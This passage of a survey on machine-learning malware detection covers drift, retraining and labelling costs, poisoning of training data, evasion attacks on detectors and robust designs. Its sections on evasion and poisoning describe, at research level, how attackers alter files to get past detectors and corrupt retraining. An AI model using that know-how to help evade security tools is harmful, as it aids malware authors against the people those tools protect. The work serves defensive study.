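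Li and colleagues found that estimating uncertainty helped when they trained detectors on apps from the original Drebin study and tested them on apps from VirusShare. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on malware and on goodware, was 77.6% for plain DeepDrebin and 87.1% with variational inference. For several detectors, setting aside the most uncertain verdicts also improved accuracy on the rest.

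The results were weaker for change over time. Li and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. Accuracy fell considerably, yet most of the detectors still gave most apps a low uncertainty. Li and colleagues conclude from this test that the detectors could not cope effectively with change over time, although in the abstract they describe uncertainty as useful under dataset shift in general.

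To test evasion, they altered about 1,100 malicious apps to mislead a substitute network they had trained, then ran the 24 detectors on these apps. Under the stronger of two attacks, DeepDrebin's accuracy on the apps fell from about 96% to 0% with all six methods of estimating uncertainty. With five of the six, the calibration error, which is the gap between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, reached its maximum of 1. These five versions rated every one of the malicious apps as practically certain to be harmless, so rejecting uncertain verdicts would have caught none of them. Two of the networks that used different features from the substitute did better, with accuracies of 84% to 94% and 66% to 81%.

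Tests that compare whole periods might not help much against an attack that uses only a few altered files, because those files would barely change the averages across the 45,000 Windows programs in each week of EMBER2024.

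## How often must a detector be retrained, and at what cost?

A drift alarm can show that a detector is out of date, but fixing it requires new training data. Developers have to collect recent files, label them as malicious or benign, and retrain the model. Retraining mostly takes computing time. The labels come either from antivirus verdicts, which take time to settle, or from human experts, who can examine only a limited number of files a day. Methods for updating a detector differ mainly in how they use these labels.

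### Ways to update a detector

The most direct method is full retraining on a schedule. At the end of each month, for example, developers label all the new files, add them to the training set and fit a new model from scratch. This takes the most labels and the most computing. Kan and colleagues estimated that their three servers, with 168 processor threads between them, would need close to three years just to extract Drebin's features from the more than 22 million apps in AndroZoo. A fixed schedule also does not adjust to changes in the data. Some updates change the model very little, and a new malware family that appears the day after an update may go undetected until the next one.

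Developers can instead retrain only when a drift alarm goes off. This saves work when there is little drift, but if malware changes in a way the alarm doesn't measure, the old model stays in use.

An incremental update continues training the existing model on recent files instead of starting over. This takes less computation, but a model that adapts to new malware can lose its ability to recognise old malware, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In their review of earlier work, Haque and colleagues report that the first study of this problem in malware detection found forgetting, and that "replay", which mixes stored older files into each update, performed better. Replay requires storage, and an antivirus company may receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day, according to Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. Time-aware tests can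 easily miss forgetting because the test files are always newer than the training files, so a model that no longer recognises a family from five years ago scores no worse unless that family returns.

In active learning, the system picks a small number of new files and experts label only those. It fails when the system picks the wrong files, for example because the model assigns high confidence to incorrect verdicts.

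The cheapest method is to train the model on its own verdicts instead of expert labels. These labels are free and available at once, but every wrong verdict becomes a wrong label that the next model learns. DroidEvolver, an Android detector, updated itself this way, and Chen and colleagues report that later research found it quickly "poisoned" itself.

### What more labels buy

Kan and colleagues measured how much a detector gains from more labels. They trained Drebin and DeepDrebin on apps from 2014, updated them every month from 2015 to 2018, and varied the share of each month's apps that were labeled. When the share was below 100%, the system chose the apps whose classification was least certain, a method called uncertainty sampling.

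| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over four years | Labels a month | Drebin, AUT for F1 | DeepDrebin, AUT for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 42 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 209 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 419 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 1,049 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 4,198 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The first few labels help far more than later ones. Labelling 1% of the apps gave nearly half of the improvement from labelling all of them. Over the first two years, Drebin scored 0.81 with either 10% of the labels or all of them.

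Even when retrained every month with complete labels, both detectors performed slightly below their cross-validation scores of 0.85 and 0.84. Each month's model has to classify the following month's apps, which include malware families that were not in its training data.

Whether a company could produce these labels depends on how many files it receives. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller and colleagues (2016) that an average company can label about 80 files a day by hand, or roughly 2,400 a month, which would be enough for the 25% row of the table but not the last row. But the 201,490 apps are only a sample of those released in these years. McFadden and colleagues compare the 80 manual reviews a day with an estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play store. At those rates, a company that wanted to cover the whole store could label 0.8% of new apps,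 which is closest to the 1% row.

Over the full four years, rejection was a poor substitute for retraining. Drebin with Transcendent left 29,391 apps unclassified and had an AUT of 0.54, while active learning reached 0.63 with 1,993 labels. An analyst still has to examine the rejected apps, and in this set-up the model was never retrained on the analyst's findings. Rejection did better over the first two years, when DeepDrebin scored 0.78 with it, about the same as with labels for 25% of the apps.

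Adjusting the proportion of malware in the training data can sometimes improve a detector without new labels. This barely raised Drebin's four-year AUT, but it did more for the Windows model that Kan and colleagues trained on EMBER. Raising the proportion from 25% to 50% lifted that model's AUT for F1 from 0.80 to 0.83, with higher recall and lower precision. The best proportion can change over time. For DeepDrebin, it was 20% with data from 2014 and 35% with data from 2015 or 2016. A developer who retrains a model but keeps its old settings may therefore lose part of the benefit.

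### Choosing which files to label

Experts can label only a few files, so the choice of files matters. Chen and colleagues tested this with fixed budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month on two Android datasets, each with about 10% malware. For APIGraph, they trained the first model on apps from 2012 and tested on apps from July 2013 to December 2018. For a newer set from AndroZoo, they trained the first model on apps from 2019 and tested on apps from July 2020 to December 2021. All the detectors used Drebin's features.

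Their own detector, which other researchers call HCC, starts with a neural network that turns each app into a short list of numbers, as CADE does. CADE treats two malware families as being as different from each other as either is from goodware. Chen and colleagues found that this often placed a new family among the harmless apps. They therefore train the network towards three goals, where *m* is a fixed distance:

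- two harmless apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be no more than *m* apart;
- two malicious apps from the same family should be as close together as possible;
- a malicious app and a harmless one should be at least 2*m* apart.

A new family should then land near other malware, even though the network has never seen it.

The same distances determine which apps go to the experts. For each new app, the system finds the most similar training apps and checks how well they agree with the verdict:

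mismatch = average of max(0, *d* − *m*) over neighbours of the predicted class + average of max(0, 2*m* − *d*) over neighbours of the other class

Here *d* is the distance to each neighbour. Suppose *m* is 1 and the model labels an app as malware. If its neighbours are all malicious apps at a distance of 0.5, the mismatch is 0. If half of them are harmless apps at a distance of 0.8, the mismatch is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The system adds a term for the classifier's uncertainty and sends the apps with the highest totals to the experts.

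Chen and colleagues compared this detector with several older methods. In most cases, the best of these was a linear support vector machine (the kind of model Drebin uses) with uncertainty sampling. The table shows the average share of malware that each detector missed. Both kept false positives below 1% throughout.

| Labels a month | APIGraph, linear model | APIGraph, HCC | AndroZoo, linear model | AndroZoo, HCC |
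|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

On APIGraph, a model that was never updated missed 38% of the malware on average. Updating the linear model with 200 labels a month reduced that to 14%, and HCC reduced it to 9%, so most of the improvement came from updating at all. The choice of method made much more difference on the newer apps in AndroZoo, where HCC missed about a third less malware than the linear model with 200 labels. Even with the largest budget, 400 labels a month, HCC still missed more than a fifth of the malware there. AndroZoo has only about 1,300 apps a month in 2021, so that budget meant labelling nearly a third of them.

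Chen and colleagues say that their method cuts labelling on APIGraph by a factor of eight, because it reached an F1 of 89.2 (out of 100) with 50 labels a month, while the best older method needed 400 to pass 89. This is correct, but the linear model had already reached 87.7 with 50 labels, so the eightfold reduction corresponds to a difference of 1.5 points in F1.

The improvement may also depend on the data. In the Hypercube test by Herzog and colleagues, HCC barely outperformed DeepDrebin when both had the same number of labels.

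The choice of files to label mattered in the case of Mecor, a ransomware family. In June 2014, both HCC and the linear model missed every Mecor sample, and the family accounted for 47% of the malware missed that month. HCC's selection rule picked some Mecor samples for labelling in June, and its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling with the linear model picked none, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. The linear model probably misclassified Mecor with high confidence, in which case uncertainty sampling would have skipped the files most useful for retraining.

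Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of retraining a neural network. A cold start trains it from scratch every month, and a warm start continues from last month's model. Their first year of training data had about 30,000 apps, so 200 new labels make up less than 1% of the training set and have little influence on a cold start. They have more influence on a warm start because the model makes its largest errors on apps it hasn't seen before, and larger errors cause larger corrections.

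The paper's results on warm starts are mixed, although it concludes that they are better for this kind of model. For an ordinary neural network with 200 labels a month, a warm start raised F1 from 87.0 to 88.5 on APIGraph and from 68.5 to 70.0 on AndroZoo. For the paper's improved version of CADE with 400 labels, it lowered F1 on AndroZoo from 77.9 to 68.0.

### Letting the detector choose when to ask

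A fixed monthly labeling budget uses the same number of labels every month, regardless of need. McFadden and colleagues built DRMD to decide whether to classify each app or pass it to an expert, so that the number of labels could vary.

DRMD classifies each app as goodware or malware, or rejects it. Training rewards a correct verdict and penalizes a wrong one by the same amount. That amount is ten times as large for malware, which makes up about a tenth of the apps, and it is larger for more recent apps. Rejecting an app that DRMD would have classified correctly brings a penalty of ten times the reward for the correct verdict. Rejecting one that it would have misclassified brings a reward of a tenth of the penalty it avoids. A further, adjustable penalty for each rejection is meant to discourage DRMD from rejecting too much. Experts label the rejected apps, and DRMD then trains on a sliding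 window of the most recent apps.

The number of apps DRMD rejected varied widely. With Drebin's features and a small penalty for rejection, it rejected about 8 apps a month on Hypercube and 7 on Transcendent. With so few new labels, its AUT was 0.63 and 0.59, only slightly better than the 0.61 and 0.58 it had without updates. With Ramda, a much smaller set of 379 features, it rejected 947 and 460 apps a month, and its AUT rose from 0.44 to 0.67 and from 0.50 to 0.66. McFadden and colleagues therefore added a fixed monthly budget, adding the most uncertain apps when DRMD rejected too few and trimming its choices when it rejected too many.

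They also tested a simpler version that only classifies, and selected apps for labelling by uncertainty sampling. These are its AUT scores with Drebin's features, next to those of the best of three conventional detectors with the same budget:

| Labels a month | Hypercube, DRMD | Hypercube, best conventional | Transcendent, DRMD | Transcendent, best conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
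| 50 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

As in the tests by Kan and colleagues, most of the gain came from the first labels. On Hypercube, DRMD gained 0.11 from the first 50 labels a month and only 0.05 from the next 350. The choice of detector made little difference with 50 to 200 labels, and gaps of a point or two may be chance because each figure comes from a single run. But on Transcendent with 400 labels, the best conventional detector was well ahead.

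Hypercube scores also depend heavily on how researchers build the dataset. McFadden and colleagues required four antivirus detections to label an app as malware and used apps from 2021 to 2023. DRMD did much worse on the version that Herzog and colleagues used, which required only two detections and included a later year.

### Retraining on an alarm

In experiments that Berruz Chungata and colleagues published in August 2026, the best alarm came within two points of the accuracy of retraining on every batch of 50 apps, while avoiding about 65% of the updates. For the Airpush family, whose apps fill 155 batches, the same reduction would mean training about 55 models instead of 155.

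This mainly shows a saving in computing. Each training set was tiny, but searching for a model's best settings could take up to 100 trials. In malware detection, labels are usually scarcer than computing. An alarm saves labels only if nobody labels the files from periods without an alarm, but the experiment assumed that labels were available as soon as each batch arrived.

The experiment also could not detect forgetting. Each new model started from scratch, learned only the newest 30 apps of the changing family, and was tested only on apps from that batch or later ones. A detector in real use would also have to recognise the family's older versions.

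### New families with few examples

A new malware family starts with few known samples, which may be too few for ordinary retraining. FARM (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) is designed for this situation. It assigns Windows malware to families rather than separating malware from goodware, and it adds a new family in two stages.

FARM compresses each file's EMBER features into 32 numbers and compares the result with clusters of known malware. If the file is too far from all of them, FARM stores it in a buffer. Once ten buffered files form a tight group, FARM treats the group as a new family and calculates its average position, called a prototype. Later files that fall near the prototype are added to the family without retraining. When enough of these files have accumulated, FARM retrains the whole model with them included.

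In tests on eight malware families that were absent from training, with 500 files each, FARM had an average F1 of 0.85 when given a few labelled examples and 0.94 after full retraining. The test included no harmless programs, so the results give little evidence of how often FARM would flag them by mistake.

FARM depends on detecting that a file is unfamiliar. It flagged 84% of the files from the eight new families, but only 20% of those from Vobfus, one of the eight. Guldemir and colleagues point out that Vobfus often installs malware from Fareit and Zbot, two families in the training data. When they removed both from training, Vobfus formed a separate cluster. FARM could be slow to create a prototype for a family like this, because most of the family's files would look like known malware and never reach the buffer.

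FARM's second stage also relies on the model's own verdicts, since files that join a new family keep the label the prototype gave them. Any file FARM assigns to the family by mistake enters the next training set with a wrong label, as happened with DroidEvolver. The ten-file minimum lowers this risk at the start, because small groups are more likely to be accidental, but it doesn't prevent later mistakes.

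### How label delay limits the benefit

In the Android tests above, labels arrive instantly and are nearly perfect. Chen and colleagues simulated the human expert with VirusTotal results collected long after the apps appeared, assuming that these become accurate over time. Kan and colleagues did much the same, citing Miller and colleagues' finding that VirusTotal's results stabilise after about a year.

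A developer who relies on antivirus engines for labels has to wait before training on new files. Under the 30-day rule that Joyce and colleagues applied to goodware in EMBER2024, for example, a developer could never train on goodware less than 30 days old.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a deployed model. Let *L* be the label delay and *T* the time between updates, both in days. On the day of an update, the newest files that the model has learned from are *L* days old. Just before the next update they are *L* + *T* days old. The average over the whole interval is:

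mean age = *L* + *T*/2

These are illustrative values, not measurements, for four possible delays:

| Label delay | Retraining every 30 days | Retraining every 7 days | Retraining daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 3.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 30 days | 45 days | 33.5 days | 30.5 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93.5 days | 90.5 days |
| 365 days | 380 days | 368.5 days | 365.5 days |

If labels arrive without delay, switching from monthly to weekly retraining cuts the average age of a model's newest training data by 77%. The reduction is 26% with a 30-day label delay and 11% with a 90-day delay. Moving from weekly to daily retraining lowers the average age by three more days. Time that developers spend testing a new model before release has the same effect as a longer label delay.

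A few days' delay in retraining matters more when malware is changing quickly. The Windows model tested on BODMAS missed about the same share of malware for nine months, so retraining it weekly would have made little difference in that period. On INTERNAL2019, models trained a month or two later caught far more of the malware in some October weeks. Kan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and McFadden and colleagues updated their models monthly, so their results don't show what weekly updates would add.

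Once label delay accounts for most of a model's age, developers gain more by getting labels sooner than by retraining more often. Human experts can help because they don't have to wait for antivirus engines to agree, which gives active learning a second advantage besides needing fewer labels. Developers could also train on provisional labels and correct them in later updates, but some malware would then enter the training data labeled as goodware, including the malicious files in EMBER2024 that every engine missed at first.

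### Attackers can supply training data

A detector that learns from incoming files learns partly from files that attackers have made. Every retraining therefore gives attackers another opportunity to poison the model, meaning to corrupt it through its training data.

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) measured how much mislabelled training files can weaken a Windows malware classifier. They took malicious files altered to evade a classifier, labelled them as harmless, and added them to the training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered malware that got past the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. In a training set of 30,000 files, 0.5% is 150 files, fewer than the 200 labels a month that Chen and colleagues tested.

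This result shows how much harm wrong labels can do once they are in the training data, but not how easily an attacker could get them there. An expert or a later antivirus scan might label the files correctly. The risk is greater for systems that train on their own verdicts or on first-day scans, because a file that fools the detector or the antivirus engines automatically receives the wrong label. Waiting for labels to settle gives the engines time to recognise some of these files, but each day of waiting adds a day to the model's age.

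Chen and colleagues warn that attackers could gradually shift a model's decision boundary even with files that experts label correctly. Active learning may be especially vulnerable because it favours unusual files, which lets outsiders influence what the experts see. Chen and colleagues consider this a risk for all published active-learning methods, including their own, and say that defending against it is an open problem.

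## How easily can a detector be evaded on purpose?

Attackers can evade a detector by changing their own files, without tampering with the detector or its training data. Published success rates for such attacks range from below 0.2% to 100%, largely because the tests differ in what the attacker knows and which files they count.

### The attacker's problem

Take a malicious program *m* that a detector flags. Let V(*m*) be the set of altered versions that still do what *m* does, let f be the detector's score and let *t* be its threshold. In the notation of Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, adapted to a detector with a score, the versions that evade it are:

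E(*m*) = { *m*′ in V(*m*) : f(*m*′) < *t* }

The attacker needs only one file that still runs and scores below the detector's threshold. A file that no longer runs is harmless, and the detector catches any file that scores above the threshold.

Research on evasion began mostly with images, where the problem is easier. An image classifier reads pixel values directly, so an attacker who calculates values that would fool it can save them as a new picture. A malware detector reads features extracted from the file. An attacker can calculate a list of features that Drebin would classify as harmless, but there may be no working program with those features, and no general method turns the list back into a program.

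The size of the change also matters less for malware than for images. An altered picture has to look the same to a person, so image research usually limits how much the pixels may change. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that nobody looks at the contents of a malicious file, so an attacker can make large changes as long as the program still works. The attacker is limited by which changes are available, not by how many are needed.

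### What a realistic attack must satisfy

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out four constraints that an attack on real files should state in advance. The first is the set of permitted changes. The second is the behaviour those changes must preserve, which researchers can only test, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Third, the altered file must be plausible, meaning an analyst who inspects it would take it for an ordinary program. Fourth, it should withstand preprocessing, such as the removal of useless code before the detector reads the file.

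These constraints lead to what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The parts of a program depend on each other, so an attacker who changes one feature usually changes others as well. If *x* is the original feature list, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the detector scores *x* + δ + η. In a linear model like Drebin, the effects of δ and η on the score add up. Suppose an app scores 0.9 above the threshold and the intended change would lower its score by 1.2. That change alone would put the app 0.3 below the threshold, so it would evade detection. But if the side effects add 0.5, the real app is still 0.2 above the threshold. Side effects can also help the attacker, and attackers can rarely calculate them in advance.

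Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when an attack on real files exists. It can exist only if some permitted change to the feature list would fool the detector. This condition is also sufficient if the attacker knows how to produce every permitted feature change in a real file. That is often possible for images, because each pixel can be set independently, but generally not for programs.

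Researchers who alter only a file's feature values can record a successful evasion when no working file has those values. They may also overrate a detector if they cap the number of features an attack may change, because real attackers face no such cap. Pierazzi and colleagues found this with a hardened version of Drebin, which required more feature changes but was no harder to evade in practice.

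### What a success rate counts

Suppose researchers start with 1,000 malicious files, of which a detector flags 800. They try to alter those 800, but their software fails on 100 of them. Of the 700 altered files, 560 score below the threshold, and 420 of those still run and do their harm. All of the following rates describe this one attack:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
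| Evading files, out of those altered without an error | 560 / 700 | 80% |
| All malware missed, including files missed before the attack | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |
| Evading files, out of those detected before the attack | 560 / 800 | 70% |
| Evading files, out of all the malware | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |
| Evading files that still work, out of those detected before | 420 / 800 | 52.5% |
| Evading files that still work, out of all the malware | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |

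The attack success rate is the share of previously detected malware that the detector misses after the attack. The 70% row shows this rate, and the 52.5% row shows it after checking that the files work. Some papers use a different denominator. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by all files submitted to the classifier, as in the 56% and 42% rows. Pierazzi and colleagues leave out apps on which their software failed, as in the 80% row.

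How easily a detector can be evaded also depends on what the attacker knows about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit files and see the response, which may be a score or just a verdict. A score is more useful because it shows whether a change brought the file closer to evading detection, even if the file was still caught. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the altered files on a substitute model and hopes that they also evade the real one.

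Each submission to the detector is a query, and more queries give an attack more chances. *Adversarial Co-Evolution* reports the average number of queries needed to find a successful version. This average leaves out the files on which the attack failed, so readers also need the success rate. An attack that takes 10 queries on each of half the files and never succeeds on the other half has an average of 10.

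The threshold matters too, because when it is set high to limit false positives, a small drop in score is enough to get under it. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a partly hardened detector and succeeded 40% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the number of files that qualified for the test also changed with the threshold, but the trend is as expected.

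### The evasion competitions

Between 2019 and 2021, a public competition invited people to get malware past machine-learning detectors. In the first round, described in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants had to get fifty malicious Windows files past three openly available models while keeping the files working. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) reports that several entrants got past all three models completely and dozens more achieved high scores. The contestants had full access to the models, an advantage few real attackers have.

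The 2020 round was more realistic. Contestants had full access to only one of the three models and received verdicts but no scores. The number of queries decided ties. A sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious files, was supposed to check that each submission still worked. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that about 60 people registered, five got working malware past at least one model, and the total number of model checks was 5,654. It isn't clear how many of the 60 seriously tried, so these numbers don't give a success rate.

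Checking that a file works is easy to get wrong. After the contest, the organisers discovered that a bug had accepted every file submitted in the last five days as working, even files that crashed. When they corrected the results, the apparent winner lost first place.

The final round ran from 6 August to 17 September 2021, according to Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021). This time contestants had submitted all six models, and each had a false positive rate below 1% on the organisers' test files. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that, for the first time, nobody achieved a perfect score. Across almost 90,000 submissions, the best models were evaded less than 0.2% of the time.

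The top contestants each got between 25 and 32 malicious files past all six models. The 0.2% overall rate is much lower because it includes every failed attempt by every contestant, and 0.2% of 90,000 is still 180. The winner evaded detection in 196 of 600 model checks, or 33%. The top attackers had also built some of the models, and CUJO AI credits their success partly to this inside knowledge.

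The models, the rules and the contestants' access all changed between the three rounds, so the improvement doesn't prove that detectors became harder to evade.

### Tests of undefended detectors

Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Drebin with full knowledge of the model, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. Drebin detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set. For each of these that the attack software could process, it produced a version that evaded detection, usually in less than two minutes. The researchers installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, which shows that the apps weren't obviously broken but not that every function still worked. They split the data at random, not by date, so that they wouldn't mistake ordinary drift for evasion.

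Li and colleagues attacked a detector designed to cope with drift, which is unusual. The detector converts each Windows program into an image and updates itself every month using 500 labelled files. They attacked only malware from August to December 2024 that all nine versions of the detector in their study had caught. A white-box attack succeeded on 100% of these files in every month and at every threshold. However, the attack changed the numbers fed to the model, not the programs themselves, so the result doesn't show that all of this malware could have evaded the detector in practice.

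Unlike the attack that succeeded 100% of the time, Li and colleagues' black-box attack altered real programs. It also had less information, and it succeeded only 13% of the time against the image-based detector, so the gap reflects both differences. The same black-box attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different model that reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues think the image-based detector did better because it responds mainly to overall patterns and barely reacts to small local changes. Whatever the reason, the success rate depends on both the attack and the detector.

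Transfer attacks fall in between. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks, both developed on a substitute model, against a random forest. The simpler attack succeeded 52.9% of the time. The more elaborate one succeeded 45.2% of the time, possibly because it was fitted too closely to the substitute.

In the largest recent test, Košťál and Jureček ran several automated attacks on each file and kept the best result. An EMBER model from 2018 detected 18,750 files from their first collection, and 18,441 of these (98.4%) evaded it after alteration. On a second collection, 92.2% did. These rates apply to an attacker who tries all of the attacks on each file, and any single attack would have done worse. Košťál and Jureček didn't check that the altered files still ran, and they acknowledge that the attack tools sometimes produce faulty files.

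The old model was also a weak target, since it detected only about 42% of the first collection before any attack, while the EMBER2024 model detected 97.6%. Attacks on the newer model had a fairly low success rate. Altering files also sometimes exposed them, and the old model detected 3,001 that it had missed before the changes.

### When no evading version exists

The set E(*m*) can be empty because, as Rullo argues, the changes that keep a program working are limited, and a detector may flag every version they can produce. In that case no attack can succeed. Even if an evading version exists, an attack may need any number of attempts to find it, so no fixed number of queries is enough for every combination of program, detector and attack.

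Rullo's result is correct but limited. He shows that evasion can't be guaranteed in general, but not that any particular malicious program is unable to evade any particular detector. For example, no malicious program can evade a detector that flags every file, but such a detector is useless. Rullo wanted to show that developers can't rely on evasion attacks to supply extra training data.

Gimenez and colleagues give a condition under which evasion is provably impossible. They call a detector robust if no permitted change can turn a detected program into an undetected one:

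if f(P) ≥ *t* and P can be changed into P′, then f(P′) ≥ *t*

If an attacker can only raise feature values, and raising a feature never lowers the score, then a program that starts at or above the threshold stays there no matter how many changes the attacker makes. For example, an attacker who can add to a count but not subtract from it can change a 6 to a 9 but not to a 2, so the score can't fall.

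The guarantee holds only for the changes that the developers listed. Gimenez and colleagues chose features that are hard to reduce for an attacker without the program's source code, so someone who has the source code may not be bound by it. It also covers only malware that the detector already catches, and a detector built this way may catch less to begin with. (That trade-off is a matter for the design of defences.)

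### How far the results apply to real products

Most of these experiments attack a single static model, which examines files without running them and doesn't change during the attack. Commercial products typically add other layers, such as signatures and monitoring of running programs, and receive regular updates. They may still catch an altered file that gets past the static model, either when it runs or after an update a few days later.

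The evidence on commercial products is mixed. Most of the ten leading antivirus engines that Košťál and Jureček tested through VirusTotal resisted their altered files well, but some other engines were highly vulnerable. They also cite an earlier attack that evaded the EMBER model 54% of the time but commercial engines only 2% of the time on average, and another whose developers reported success rates of 93% and 99% against two commercial products. When the organisers of the 2020 competition uploaded ten of the original files to VirusTotal, an average of 79% of engines detected them, compared with 62% for the winner's altered versions.

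VirusTotal results are an imperfect guide to the protection customers get, because vendors may configure their engines differently there and leave out features such as analysis on their own servers. This could make products look easier to evade than they are.

Other features of the experiments could make evasion look harder than it is. The automated attacks work within a fixed set of changes and a limited number of attempts, while a skilled person can rewrite a program entirely. Attackers also don't need a high success rate. If each altered file had an independent 13% chance of getting past a detector, an attacker who tried 20 files would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, since a detector that catches one version of a program will often catch the next, so the true figure would probably be lower, though still well above 13%.

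## Can a detector be built to resist drift and evasion?

Retraining restores a detector after its performance has declined, but it requires new labels each time. Some researchers have tried to build detectors that need less retraining by training them to rely on signs of malware that persist over time. Others harden detectors against deliberate evasion. A detector in real use faces both drift and evasion, so it matters whether a remedy for one strengthens or weakens the defense against the other.

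### Relying less on features that fade

Angioni and colleagues ranked Drebin's features by how much each one lowered malware scores over time, and then used the ranking to train a more stable linear model. They took the 100 most harmful features and capped their weights at a fixed size *r*:

−*r* ≤ *w*ⱼ ≤ *r*, for each unstable feature *j*

The other weights are not capped. One of the capped features, an app's request to be notified when another app is installed, had been lowering the average malware score by about 0.022 a month. With its weight capped at 0.2, it can lower the average by at most 0.0064 a month. But while the feature is still common, it also adds no more than 0.2 to a malicious app's score, so the model detects somewhat less malware at the start.

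Angioni and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The uncapped model's recall started at 76.4%, fell to 28.8% by month 16 and recovered to 45.3% by month 21. With a cap of 0.2, recall started below 70%, mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, and ended at 35.8% in month 22, the last month with enough apps to judge. With a looser cap of 0.8, it started at 69.4% and was 43.2% in month 22. At low false positive rates, the uncapped model was best at first but fell behind both capped models around month 10. A company that retrains every month would therefore do worse with the caps, while one that updates once a year or less might do better.

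The caps may not explain the whole difference. Only two of the 20 unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list had an original weight above 0.8, yet the model with that cap started 7 points lower than the uncapped one. The capped models were also trained with a different procedure, which could account for some of the difference.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, object that this approach assumes each feature's importance rises or falls steadily and mainly suits linear models. They blame the usual way of training, which pools all the files and minimises the average error. A pattern that worked very well one year and badly the next can still look good on average, so the model learns it.

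TIF sorts the training apps by the date they were observed, treats each period as a separate environment, and penalises the model for relying on patterns that work in only some of them. The general form of the objective is:

total loss = Σ (average error in period *e*) + λ × penalty, summed over the periods *e*

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty that TIF builds on measures how quickly the error in each period would change if the model's scores were scaled up or down for that period alone. Suppose a feature is nine times as common in malware as in goodware one year, and equally common in both the next. Any single weight will be too small for the first year or too large for the second, so the penalty pushes the model towards features whose association with malware stays the same. TIF also represents each class by several reference points instead of one, because malware includes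 many dissimilar families.

Zheng and colleagues argue that such lasting features exist. Early and later versions of the adware Airpush have different code, but both fetch advertisements from a remote server and keep showing them from the background. Hiddad, another adware family, does much the same. The Airpush model that Chow and colleagues trained caught only about half of the family's later apps, so ordinary training may well miss what the versions share.

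Zheng and colleagues report that, on ten years of Android apps, TIF slows decay and outperforms earlier methods, especially soon after deployment. That would make TIF, unlike the capped model, useful to companies that retrain often. But a pattern that held through every past period can still fail in the next one. TIF also addresses only natural drift, since Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who know the detection method.

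### Adding what a program does

Trident instead adds information about behaviour. Saul and colleagues gave a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reports of what malicious Windows programs did in a sandbox and asked it to write detection rules. They then tested every rule on 7,006 harmless programs and discarded any that flagged even one. For example, the model treated changes to the computer's internet proxy settings as suspicious, but 158 of the harmless programs made such changes too. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed all the checks.

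Many rules described the same behaviour, so Saul and colleagues grouped similar ones. A program that matches no group counts as harmless, one that matches more than six groups counts as malicious, and the rest are uncertain. Trident then takes a majority vote among these rules, a decision-tree model that uses static features, and the language model's own reading of the sandbox report. It consults the language model only when the other two disagree.

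The rules and the decision trees came from files that appeared by September 2019, and the test covered the next twelve months. These are the averages:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static decision trees, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Static decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Behaviour rules plus language model | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
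| Trident, never updated | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

Most of the benefit came late, so the averages understate it. By September 2020, the static model's F1 had fallen to 0.91, while Trident's was 0.975, the same as at the start. That month, the behaviour rules with the language model missed about 5.4% of the malware (calculated from the published rates for known and new families), while the static model missed 17.1%. Static features change whenever someone rebuilds a program, but a new family often does the same things as an old one.

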